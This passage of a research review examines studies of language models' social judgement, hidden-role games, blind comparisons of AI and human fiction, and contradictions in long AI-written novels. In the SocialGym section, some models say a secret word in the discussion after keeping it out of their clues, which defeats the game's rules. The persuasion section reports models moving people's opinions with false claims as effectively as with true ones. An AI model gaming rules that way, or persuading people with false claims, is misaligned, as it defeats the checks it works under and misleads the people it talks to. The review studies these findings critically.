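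Training on human judgements is one possible remedy. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) reports fine-tuning video models on people's choices of the odd one out among three clips. It gives examples where a fine-tuned model came to agree with people and others where it still didn't.

### Games with other players

In the party game Wavelength, players guess where on a scale a friend would place something. *TUX* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game to measure unspoken agreement between people and models. In a typical item, a person and a model each place "beach" on a scale from "calm" to "crowded", and there is no right answer. If the person chooses 0.3 and the model chooses 0.6, they are 0.3 apart and score 0.7 for that item. The pair's overall score, the Tacit Understanding Index, is the average over six items.

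The 241 human players were all American. The researchers invented 200 life stories and had four small open-weight models answer as those characters. The main results come from Qwen3-14B. When the researchers paired each person with the character whose personality was most similar, the average score was 0.667, compared with 0.651 for all possible pairings. This difference is tiny, though too consistent to be chance. Two pointers placed at random would be a third of the scale apart on average, which also gives 0.667. People don't place pointers at random, so this is only a rough baseline, but it shows how little agreement the matching achieved.

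The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the researchers told the people to guess what a like-minded peer would choose, while the models answered for their characters. Testing pairs of people under the same rules would make the score easier to interpret, as would testing larger models. For now, TUX mainly shows that a life story and a personality profile are not enough to make a small model judge things as a particular person does.

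In games with rules, nobody needs to judge who played well. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) introduces a set of 22 such games, from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Werewolves, in which a few players secretly belong to the other side and the rest must find them by talking. Ten models played against one another: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and seven open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o did best. No humans played, so the ratings only compare the models with each other.

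No model was good at everything. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest overall, came first in three games, including one about bluffing a customs inspector. GPT-5-mini was the best at leading missions in a game with hidden saboteurs, but only average as a saboteur. When it bargained over tokens, it accepted 81 per cent of the offers that gave it less than half. This weakness would lose it money in the business simulations where models haggle with suppliers.

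He and colleagues also compared the rankings with those on other tests. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means two tests rank the ten models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. FANToM tests theory of mind with questions about what people in a conversation know, and MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning.

| SocialGym measure | FANToM | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
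| Hidden-role games | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Economic games | 0.41 | −0.05 |

Success in the hidden-role games correlates with theory-of-mind scores (0.87) and almost as strongly with general ability (0.81). With only ten models, that difference means little. The link to theory of mind is more specific in Chameleon, where all players but one know a secret word and must hint at it without giving it away. Success at keeping the secret correlated at 0.85 with theory-of-mind scores, but no higher than about 0.5 with general tests. Some of the stronger models kept the word out of their clues, as the rules required, but defeated the purpose by saying it in the discussion afterwards.

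To improve the models' play, the researchers had them review their own games and write themselves a strategy guide. This helped some models in some games but not others. If the models already had the skill and only needed a reminder, the guides would probably have worked better, though the guides may have been bad because weak players wrote them.

### Deciding what to say next

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SocialArena, a test in which models act in social scenes and people judge which of two models did better. In one of its 5,702 scenes, two former colleagues meet in a café. Alex's company has just raised money, and Jamie, still at the old firm, mentions that he was answering emails at two in the morning. The model plays Alex and writes what Alex thinks Jamie is feeling, then what Alex says or does. At least three people compare each pair of replies without knowing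 which models wrote them.

The researchers tested fifteen models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 received the three highest ratings, which were similar. The researchers did not include replies written by people, so the leaderboard can't show whether GPT-5.1 plays Alex as well as a decent novelist would. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, and an Alibaba model wrote the scenes, which may have helped Qwen3-Max, even though the judges did not know which model wrote each reply.

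The judges had to give reasons, and their most frequent complaints were about what the character did rather than how well the model had read the other person. Wang and colleagues conclude that models understand social situations better than they act in them. That would fit with the chatbots that pick the tactful option from a list, but the complaints are weaker evidence than they seem, because judges may have more to say about a character's actions than about its private reasoning. Some judges also complained that the models failed to bring matters to a conclusion, which is hard to do in one reply.

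Wang and colleagues also think that social intelligence is largely separate from problem-solving, because some models with similar coding scores were far apart here. SocialGym's overall ranking, by contrast, correlates at 0.79 with MMLU-Pro. Both results can be right, because SocialGym compares very small models with much larger ones, which are better at most things. The leading models solve problems about equally well, so other differences between them become visible.

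The researchers checked whether LLM judges could replace human judges. On 152 pairs of replies, with four possible verdicts, a person picked at random from the pool agreed with the experts 84 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models agreed with the experts 43 to 45 per cent of the time. LLM judges did far better in SocialGym, where their scores matched the winner in 92.5 per cent of comparisons, but the rules there had already determined who won. Where quality depends on how people respond, a model trained on an LLM judge's verdicts would be learning something rather different from human opinion.

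### Changing people's minds

Four experiments on persuasion provide the best evidence that models can affect real people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had 6,923 people chat by text with either a person or a model that was trying to change their mind. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how far people's ratings moved, compared with those of others who chatted about something unrelated.

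| Human persuaders | Points moved by them | Further points moved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the policies, did eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. Forty-three later had eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the model, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved slightly, perhaps by chance, but still lost to the model by 4.1 points.

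The model finally lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human speed and length, and the two then did equally well. It normally replied within a second and wrote nearly 300 words at a time, whereas a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The researchers think it wins by making more factual claims, about 37 in a conversation compared with 12 when slowed down. True and false claims worked about equally well, and people could hardly tell them apart.

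The model won partly because it types faster, and the researchers had also told it to rely on information because earlier studies had found that this works best. But a model that draws with champion debaters at 55 words a message is still a very good persuader. It probably could not do that without a fair idea of what matters to people, even if it learned this entirely from text.

The fourth experiment measured actual donations. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the model as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

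The effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months later, the models' influence on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. When participants had a new chance to donate after about four and a half months, neither kind of conversation had a measurable effect. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants and usually talked with them for less than 15 minutes, so they had no relationship to protect. A manager who wins an argument with a false claim has to keep working with colleagues who may later find out it was false.

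## Do readers prefer short fiction by models or by people?

A short-story writer has to guess where a reader's attention will slip, without the replies that let a persuader change course in a conversation. Researchers can test those guesses by showing people stories without saying who wrote them. In most recent tests of this kind, general readers liked the models' stories at least as much as the human ones. Readers trained in creative writing strongly preferred human prose, until researchers fine-tuned a model on the books of the author it had to imitate.

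### Imitating fifty authors

The most detailed of these tests appears in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers preregistered it, recording their questions and planned analysis in advance. They chose 50 admired authors, including Margaret Atwood, Haruki Murakami and Sally Rooney. For each author, three writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote an excerpt of up to 450 words in that author's style. The 28 writers who took part earned $75 an excerpt and had no time limit.

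The writers worked from a brief containing 20 passages by the author, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what happens in a real passage by the author. One brief described a scene from Ottessa Moshfegh's novel *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same briefs. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

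For the second part of the study, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut each book into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the copy to write the passage from the description. They did not train on the passages that the briefs were based on.

The 28 writers also judged excerpts, but never their own. The other judges were 516 college-educated people from the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each judge saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In separate comparisons, they were also shown the author's original and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. This produced 10,920 judgements.

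Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 favours the human writers. General readers chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt as the better written about 70 times in 100, so its odds of winning were 70 to 30, or 2.33. The human excerpt's odds were 30 to 70, or 0.43. Dividing 2.33 by 0.43 gives an odds ratio of about 5.4.

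An odds ratio calculated this way makes the gap in votes look larger than it is. Trained readers' odds ratio for the prompted models was 0.13, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as an eight-fold preference for human writing. That ratio means the AI excerpts won about 27 comparisons in 100, so they lost by a little under three to one. The table gives each odds ratio, followed by the share of comparisons that the AI excerpt won.

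| Readers and model | Better written | Closer to the author's style |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, prompted models | 0.13 (27%) | 0.16 (29%) |
| General readers, prompted models | 1.82 (57%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Trained readers, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 1.87 (58%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 5.42 (70%) | 16.65 (80%) |

General readers preferred even the prompted models' prose to human prose. Trained readers clearly preferred human prose to the prompted models', but they modestly preferred the fine-tuned models' prose, choosing it 58 per cent of the time. That figure has a margin of error from about 52 to 63 per cent and is based on only 30 AI excerpts, one from each fine-tuned model.

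### What fine-tuning removed

Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted models' excerpts, 3 per cent of the fine-tuned models' and none of the human ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the more likely Pangram rated a text to be machine-written, the less trained readers liked it. This link was much weaker among general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated how much of the link among trained readers could be explained by features of style that software can count. The density of clichés accounted for 16 per cent of it, and three features together accounted for 25 per cent. After fine-tuning, the share due to clichés fell to about 1 per cent, which was not distinguishable from zero.

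Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning won over the trained readers by removing such quirks. Clichés probably played a part, but the three features leave about three-quarters of the link unexplained. Trained readers were reacting to something beyond those three, much as the editor can feel a chapter drag without being able to say why. The drop after fine-tuning is also weaker evidence than it looks, because once Pangram flags almost nothing, its scores vary too little to predict much about readers' preferences.

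GPT-4o could probably already write this well, but prompting it with twenty sample passages and a description of the style didn't bring the ability out, whereas a small amount of fine-tuning did. If fine-tuning had taught the model to write, more training text should have produced better imitations, but the amount of text made no measurable difference. Similarly, Elkins (2026) recalls in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* that, before ChatGPT existed, she and a colleague got distinctive authorial voices out of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by fine-tuning them on single authors. Fine-tuning GPT-4o and generating 100,000 words of raw output cost a median of $81 per author, while the human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length.

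But Chakrabarty and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model only on the author whose books it had learned from, so knowledge gained from those books may have helped too. A better test would be to ask the model fine-tuned on Rooney's books for a ghost story in no particular author's style, and see whether trained readers still liked the prose.

The models also didn't have to make the hardest decisions, because the briefs gave them characters and events that a novelist had already chosen. The study therefore measures how well a model writes a given scene. It doesn't test whether a model can judge the timing of events in a story, such as whether a quarrel comes too late. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the fine-tuned models were trained on everything an author had published, while the human writers had 20 passages to go on. The writers were also imitating someone else for $75,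 and their own best stories might have done better.

### Why the two groups of readers disagree

Trained readers mostly agreed with one another about which excerpt was better, while general readers agreed little more often than chance. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of the prompted excerpts, kappa was 0.41 for trained readers and 0.08 for general readers. Two trained readers who saw the same pair agreed roughly three times in four, and two general readers only slightly more than half the time. On the fine-tuned excerpts, kappa was 0.67 for trained readers and 0.12 for general readers.

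General readers probably agreed so little because their tastes differ a great deal, even though they lean towards the AI's prose on average. If so, knowing what most of them chose is a poor guide to what any one of them will like. Random clicking can also produce low agreement, but the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, and random clicking would have given the AI excerpts 50 per cent of the votes, not 57 or 70. The trained readers agreed because they came from similar programmes and had learned similar standards, which other readers are free to reject.

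A follow-up paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), looks at the reasons the 28 writers and 131 general readers gave for their choices. General readers mostly praised flow, organisation and clarity. They often said that an excerpt was easier to follow, or that it moved them, without saying how. The writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence construction. A fluent, conventional paragraph does well by the general readers' criteria but may do badly by the writers'.

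Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had sometimes preferred the AI's work. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their own expertise. Some also came to value the process and intention behind writing more, and the quality of the finished text less. This could be a way to protect their professional pride, but many readers with no such pride at stake also care who wrote a story.

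### The name on the story

In *Bot or not* (2026), Sears and Weisberg of Villanova University separated the effect of who wrote a story from the effect of who readers were told wrote it. They took three short stories from established literary journals and had ChatGPT write three similar ones, according to The Indian Express. In the first experiment, 1,682 Americans each read one of the six stories, which took about five minutes, and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. The researchers told half of them that a person had written the story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it.

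Readers rated the AI stories 6 per cent higher for quality and 8 per cent higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). They also rated stories higher when they were labelled as written by people, whether or not the label was true. Readers gave the highest ratings to AI stories they believed people had written, The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports. Sears and Weisberg suggest that AI fiction is more fluent, easier to understand and more upbeat, and that a model smooths away individual quirks because it learns from so many writers.

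With 1,682 readers, the experiment gives a precise comparison of these six stories but much weaker evidence about stories in general, because one unusually difficult story among the three human ones could have produced the whole difference. Stories from literary journals are also written for people who read those journals, and most participants probably don't.

Tests with other stories mostly got similar results. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, four by AI and four by well-known writers. The 964 people who voted rated the AI stories higher on average, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, found a slight preference for two ChatGPT-4o stories over one by Alberto Moravia, but the study had only 20 readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues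 cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages, of whom 54 per cent preferred the AI's.

The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) provides some contrary evidence. It describes research in which ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as human ones but less engaging. Readers also gave lower ratings to any story they believed was AI-written. Chu, one of the researchers, said AI was good at being consistent, logical and coherent.

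Readers rate stories lower when told that AI wrote them, and this effect is much better established than the preference for AI stories. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports on 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, and University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that the bias persisted even when researchers took steps to reduce it. Readers may value a story partly because they think a person meant it. None of the four explanations of a poor result covers this case, because the model hasn't failed at anything when the same words get a lower rating under an AI label. Better prose would not remove the penalty.

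However, most readers can't apply that preference without a label. In two further experiments, Sears and Weisberg gave 905 people a human story and an AI story and asked which was which. About 40 per cent answered correctly in the first experiment and 52 per cent in the second, run some months later, when more people had used AI. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the first result suggests that readers noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. People who judged by the language or by their own enjoyment tended to be wrong, as they would be if they liked the AI story better and assumed that the better story was human.

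People who said they knew AI systems well did better at this task, but people who said they knew literature well did not. That may be a problem for literary prizes. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that in 2026 readers claimed three of the five winning entries for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize were AI-written. A detection program supported the claim, but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive.

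### Thousands of stories with one plot

In all these experiments, people read at most a handful of stories by a model. Rettberg and Wigers (2025) collected 11,800 for *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, with prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story".

Most of the stories share a plot. In the typical American story, a woman returns to her small home town after stressful years in the city. An old neighbour tells her that people are leaving, or that a developer wants to knock down the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay. In the Norwegian stories, a girl goes into the forest and meets spirits, who warn her of developers or bad weather, and she also brings her village together. In one Ghanaian story, young people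 have forgotten their traditions because of their phones, so the heroine holds a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. Romance is almost absent, and conflicts are minor.

Rettberg and Wigers observe that each of these stories appears to be about a particular person in a particular place. Only someone who reads many of them notices that local details such as the fjords and olive trees are interchangeable.

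This explains how readers can enjoy one such story but would be bored by a thousand. Suppose a reader gives the festival story 7 out of 10 the first time she comes across it, and one point less each time after that, because she sees the ending coming sooner. She gives human stories, which all differ, a steady 6. In an experiment where each person reads one story, the model would win 7 to 6. After five stories, the model's average would be 5 and the human average would still be 6. Freshness, which is collective knowledge in Collins's sense, depends on what else people have been reading, so no one can judge it from a single story.

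*Generative AI enhances individual creativity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) compared stories by writers who could ask AI for up to five story ideas with stories by writers who had no such help. Readers found the AI-assisted stories better written, more enjoyable and less boring, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

Part of the sameness in Rettberg and Wigers's collection comes from sending the same short prompt 50 times per country and never asking for anything unusual. They also had no comparison set of 11,800 human stories written to the same instructions. A larger model might vary its plots more. But Elkins reports that a study in her laboratory found the same names, places, jobs and themes recurring across five AI systems. Characters in stories about immigrants mostly went to Chicago or New York. Characters in stories about Indigenous people were guardians of nature,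 even when the prompt asked for no stereotypes.

Elkins blames much of this on the training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. Human raters and safety rules steer the model away from controversy, but a story needs conflict. She also blames vague prompts and the default settings of chat programs, which favour likely words over surprising ones. She has not tested these causes separately, but if she is right, the model can write better than it usually does.

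The usual way of training on human approval could make a model's stories too similar even if every rater had excellent taste. A reward model normally scores one story at a time, so repeating a plot doesn't lower the score. If the festival plot scores slightly higher than other plots, training keeps making it more likely. To correct this, developers would have to reward the model for a varied collection of stories, and people would have to read the whole collection. Chakrabarty and colleagues did get 30 different voices by fine-tuning on 30 authors, but with one excerpt from each model, nobody could tell whether the one fine-tuned on Rooney would keep writing the same scene.

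### How newer models are scored

The trained readers' verdict on prompted models covers only models from 2024. Public leaderboards compare newer models on creative writing, usually by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous replies or by having an LLM judge score each story against a list of criteria.

Ranking high on either kind of leaderboard would not show that a 2026 model can satisfy trained readers. Visitors who vote are mostly general readers, who already preferred the prompted models of 2024. LLM judges are a doubtful substitute for experts, as the SocialArena tests showed. Both methods also tend to score replies one at a time, so a model that always tells the festival story could do very well. The most useful next experiment would repeat the 50-author comparison with current models and trained readers, and have each reader judge together ten stories by the same model.

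### Whose taste counts?

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that general readers are a better guide to the market because they resemble the people who buy books. But the resemblance is loose, since the general readers in their study were paid to compare excerpts they had not chosen, in the styles of literary authors many would never have chosen to read. Low agreement among readers also matters, because a novel doesn't have to please the average reader. A book that one reader in twenty loves and the rest dislike would lose nearly every blind comparison and could still sell very well.

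Even so, general readers decide what happens to popular fiction, and they have few objections to AI prose. They were satisfied with a page or a five-minute story that an old model wrote from an ordinary prompt. Sameness may also do less harm in popular fiction than elsewhere. Rettberg and Wigers note that Hallmark, the American maker of sentimental television films, was producing very similar stories for years before AI. Its viewers know roughly how each film will end. But a writer of romance or crime still has to reach the expected ending in a new way, and a 450-word excerpt can't show whether a model can do that.

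Agents, editors and prize juries usually decide which literary fiction reaches many readers, and they judge more like the trained group. They would probably have rejected most of what the prompted models of 2024 wrote. Fine-tuned models can satisfy them in short passages, but only by copying an author they already know. Writers whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed thought that creative writing programmes should respond to AI by favouring exceptional and unique styles. The models in the study had to reproduce existing voices, so it is still unknown whether a model could produce a new one that trained readers would admire.

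## What goes wrong when a model writes a whole novel?

Chakrabarty and colleagues kept their excerpts to 450 words partly because a writer has to sustain voice and quality through a work of any length, so a short sample already tests for them. They add that people also write novels piece by piece. A good novel needs good pages, but it also has to meet requirements that come with its length and can't be judged from any single page.

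In a detective novel of 100,000 words, an inspector's brother who dies in chapter two can't telephone her in chapter thirty. If she trusts her sergeant at the start and arrests him at the end, something in between has to change her mind. A clue such as the gardener's muddy boots must appear early and seem so unimportant that readers forget it. The author also has to judge when readers need a new suspect and when they need a quiet dinner scene. Software can check later chapters against the brother's death, but nobody can check mechanically whether the dinner scene comes at the right moment.

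*A long-novel coordinate system, used in reverse*, an essay that an engineering student in China drafted with AI help, describes two faults in long AI fiction. The chapters contain plenty of explanation and conversation but few irreversible changes, and passages meant to build suspense often give the answer away halfway through. These are one reader's impressions, without counts to support them. A check for contradictions would miss both faults.

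### Contradictions

Researchers have mostly measured contradictions, which are the easiest of these faults to count. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, March 2026) tested 21 models and writing systems with 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Each prompt supplied a bare plot, an opening, an outline, or a fixed beginning and ending.

An error was usually a pair of passages that could not both be true. In one story, a patient is named Michael Johnson in his file and Robert Wilson on his identity card. The researchers' 19 types of error also included abandoned plot threads and unexplained changes of style. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, searched each story for suspicious passages, compared them in pairs and quoted the evidence for each contradiction. The researchers then divided the number of errors by the story's length to get a rate per 10,000 words.

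| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length (words) | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.11 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.54 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| Grok 4 | 0.67 | 2,765 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

The judge found one error in about every eleven of GPT-5's stories. GPT-4o did equally well per story, but only because it stopped after 1,241 words. Newer models still often miss a requested length. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) asked models for 10,000 words in one go. Only 21 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts came within 2,000 words of that length, compared with 74 per cent of GPT-5.6 Luna's.

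Errors rose roughly in proportion to length. If the rates held for a novel of 100,000 words, the judge would find about one contradiction in GPT-5's book and five in Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The true numbers would be higher, because the judge found only 55 per cent of the 1,000 errors that Li and colleagues planted in 200 stories. Two professional web novelists found even fewer, between 14 and 17 per cent. But they earned $1 a story and finished all 200 in two days, or about six minutes a story in a ten-hour day, so their score is weak evidence of what a careful reader would notice.

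Most errors concerned factual details or the order of events. Li and colleagues report that contradictions cluster between 40 and 60 per cent of the way through a story, but of the seven types of error for which they give averages, five fall before the 40 per cent mark. The contradicted fact typically appeared about a fifth of the way in. Conflicting dates and places were nearly a third of the story apart, or some 2,700 words in a story of 9,000, while confusions of viewpoint appeared almost immediately after the text they contradicted. Dates and places therefore seem to go wrong because the model loses track of distant text, but this can't explain why a narrator switches from "I" to "she" within a page.

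The researchers also measured how uncertain two small Qwen models were about each next word. Uncertainty was 12 and 19 per cent higher in passages with errors than in the stories as a whole, and they propose using high uncertainty as a warning sign. But names, dates and numbers are harder to predict than ordinary words, so the comparison should have been with correct names, dates and numbers.

The judge also can't distinguish accidental contradictions from deliberate ones, such as those created by a lying narrator or a surprise ending. Much good fiction depends on such reversals.

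### Surprise that later seems inevitable

Elkins gives three reasons why fiction is hard for models to generate, and a story without contradictions could still fail for all three. The first, which she calls narrative causation, is that an event must surprise readers when it happens and seem inevitable afterwards.

Her example is *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy dismisses Elizabeth as "tolerable, but not handsome enough to tempt me", she finds him arrogant, and he is far above her in rank. She prefers the charming officer Wickham, who tells her that Darcy has wronged him. Then Darcy gives his side of the story in a letter, and she realises that she has misjudged both men. The letter is a shock, but readers can now see that Wickham was evasive from the start and that Darcy's conduct was consistent. His kindness to his tenants and his rescue of her sister Lydia confirm it. Anyone who knows the genre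 expects the couple to marry, but readers can't foresee how two such people could come to want to.

A language model picks each word based on the words before it. Elkins argues that this favours whatever is likely locally, and that current models have no mechanism for working backwards from an intended effect. For example, the most likely next sentence about a charming officer like Wickham would show his charm, but the reason to make him slightly evasive comes some twenty chapters later.

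But Austen also wrote one word after another. She could plant the evasions because she knew about the letter in advance, or because she went back and added them. She had time to revise, since she finished a first version by 1797 and published the novel in 1813. If a model first writes an outline that includes the letter, the letter comes before chapter one in the text it works from and can influence every sentence. The model can also draft the book, read it and rewrite the early chapters.

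Elkins concedes much of this. She compares the task to a problem in which only the finished sequence can be scored, and proposes that models generate several plots and then assess each one. The only method that has worked for her is repeated drafting with a person involved. Her argument therefore applies to a model that writes a novel in one pass without a plan. For a model that plans and revises, the difficulty is the judgement task of deciding which of ten possible plots will surprise readers and still convince them.

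### Small details and long moods

Elkins's second reason is that a detail's importance can change after the reader has passed it. A mystery may introduce the murderer as one more dinner guest, and the dinner only becomes important after the murder. Other details never matter to the plot. Flaubert mentions a barometer that plays no part in the story, and the critic Roland Barthes argued that such objects make a fictional room feel real. Elkins says that models treat frequent, recent or emphasised words as the important ones, and that attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier words, cannot revise those weights after a revelation.

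This claim overstates the technical limit. A model recalculates its attention for every new word, so it can give the dinner guest little weight while writing chapter three and a great deal while writing chapter thirty. Only its internal encoding of chapter three stays fixed, and it can reread the chapter if it needs to.

Tests of whether models understand whole books support Elkins better. In NoCha, models judged claims about novels. They scored 59.8 per cent when a single sentence was enough to judge the claim and 41.6 per cent when they had to reason across the book. In NovelQA, models failed on questions whose evidence was scattered through the book. Both tests and their results date from 2024.

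Wan and Chen ran a newer but easier test, planting 120 contradictions in stories of up to about 100,000 words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged every one as some kind of error, even when the two statements were 101,000 words apart. A weaker model had found 93 per cent in the shorter stories and 53 per cent in the longer ones. However, the planted statements were conspicuous, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also raised false alarms on 79 per cent of the harmless pairs inserted as a control. Most of these alarms concerned a change of style caused by the insertion, but the model reported a quarter of the harmless pairs as the type of contradiction being tested. It put 119 of the 120 real contradictions in the right category, so a current model can apparently connect distant passages that openly clash, though it might still overlook a dinner guest who contradicts nothing in the story.

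Writing the dinner scene also takes a different skill from understanding it. An author who has already chosen the murderer has to guess what readers she has never met will overlook, rather than reinterpret the scene herself. That guess takes tacit social knowledge.

The third reason is that emotion has to work at the level of the word, the sentence, the scene and the whole book at once. Elkins and her colleague Jon Chun have used software to score how positive or negative each passage of a novel is and smooth the scores into a curve. They found rising and falling curves in hundreds of novels, including Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, where very little happens. A climax therefore depends on prose that has been growing more negative for some time, and Elkins thinks current models can't plan far enough ahead to do this.

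Her evidence is that AI fiction is emotionally flat. Reviewers said this of *Death of an Author*, a 2023 mystery that Stephen Marche produced largely with AI, and a 2024 study by Tian and colleagues found that models' stories were uniformly positive and had little tension. But she also reports that performance in that study improved by over 40 per cent when the researchers supplied explicit features of story structure. Instructions don't change a model's architecture, so the models could apparently write with more tension but didn't do so by default.

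### Architecture or politeness?

Elkins attributes all three problems to architecture. She attributes others, such as avoiding conflict and following instructions too literally, to the training that makes a model a polite assistant. She also suspects that larger training sets contain more predictable web writing, such as fan fiction.

Her early experiments help separate the two causes. One system from before ChatGPT improvised sexual jokes and invited people to smoke weed, which no company would want from its assistant. Politeness training probably removed some of that liveliness. But the early models wrote good dialogue and scenes for only a page or two, and she never got a long, coherent story from them. Undoing the politeness training might therefore bring back the conflict but still not produce a novel.

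Emotional flatness could come from a model's architecture or from its training, since a model trained to be pleasant may write placid prose whatever its architecture. Researchers could give the same outline to a model before and after that training and compare how emotion rises and falls in the resulting books. If only the book written after the training were flat, the architecture would not be the cause.

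### Outlines and running records

The most common way to address problems in long fiction is to have the model write an outline before the chapters. An outline can establish who the murderer is, but it doesn't include details the model invents while writing the chapters, such as a scar in chapter four. Many systems therefore also keep a summary that the model rewrites after every chapter.

Wan and Chen show how a summary can introduce errors. In one fantasy story, a prophecy-stone sings when it meets two of the chosen heroes. After several rewrites, the summary described the stone as pulsing and humming, and a later chapter described it as singing for the first time since well before either meeting. The summary was 2,644 words long, so the error came from careless paraphrasing rather than lack of space.

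Their system, NSTAgent, replaces the summary with a structured record and works as follows:

1. The model writes a premise of about 300 words and turns it into a chapter outline. Longer books also get a synopsis and a division into acts. After this the outline can't change.
2. Before each chapter, the model receives the outline and the current record, but none of the earlier chapters. It can search or reread them if it needs to.
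3. The model writes the chapter, and the program rejects any draft more than 20 per cent too long or too short.
4. If the model notices a factual slip in this chapter or an earlier one, it can correct the passage.
5. The model updates the record. One part lists where each character is and what he or she wants, knows and owns. Another lists past events that the outline doesn't mention. The last lists promises to the reader, such as a planted clue or a threatened confrontation, and the model deletes each promise once the story has kept it.

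The final record for one 110,700-word novel listed 17 characters, 153 events and six open promises, and was about a sixth as long as the book. A 100,000-word story cost $1.32 to generate with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The researchers compared this record with a rewritten summary, using the same models and outlines. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the only judge. It counted contradictions only in roughly the last 10,000 words of each story, because a judge that has to list every error in a long book misses many of them.

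| Contradictions per 10,000 words | Stories of 10,000 words | Stories of 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with summary | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with record | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with summary | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with record | 6.8 | 7.2 |

These counts are many times higher than those in the March study, which used a different judge and different instructions. The judge in this study also often counted one error several times. The higher counts therefore don't mean that newer models are worse, and the counts are mainly useful for comparisons within a study.

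With the record, the error rate barely rises as the book gets ten times longer. Nobody retrained the models, so they could already write more consistently when given better notes. The record improved the judge's scores for writing quality much less, from 8.96 to 9.20 out of 10 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 9.06 to 9.24 for GPT-5.6 Luna at 100,000 words.

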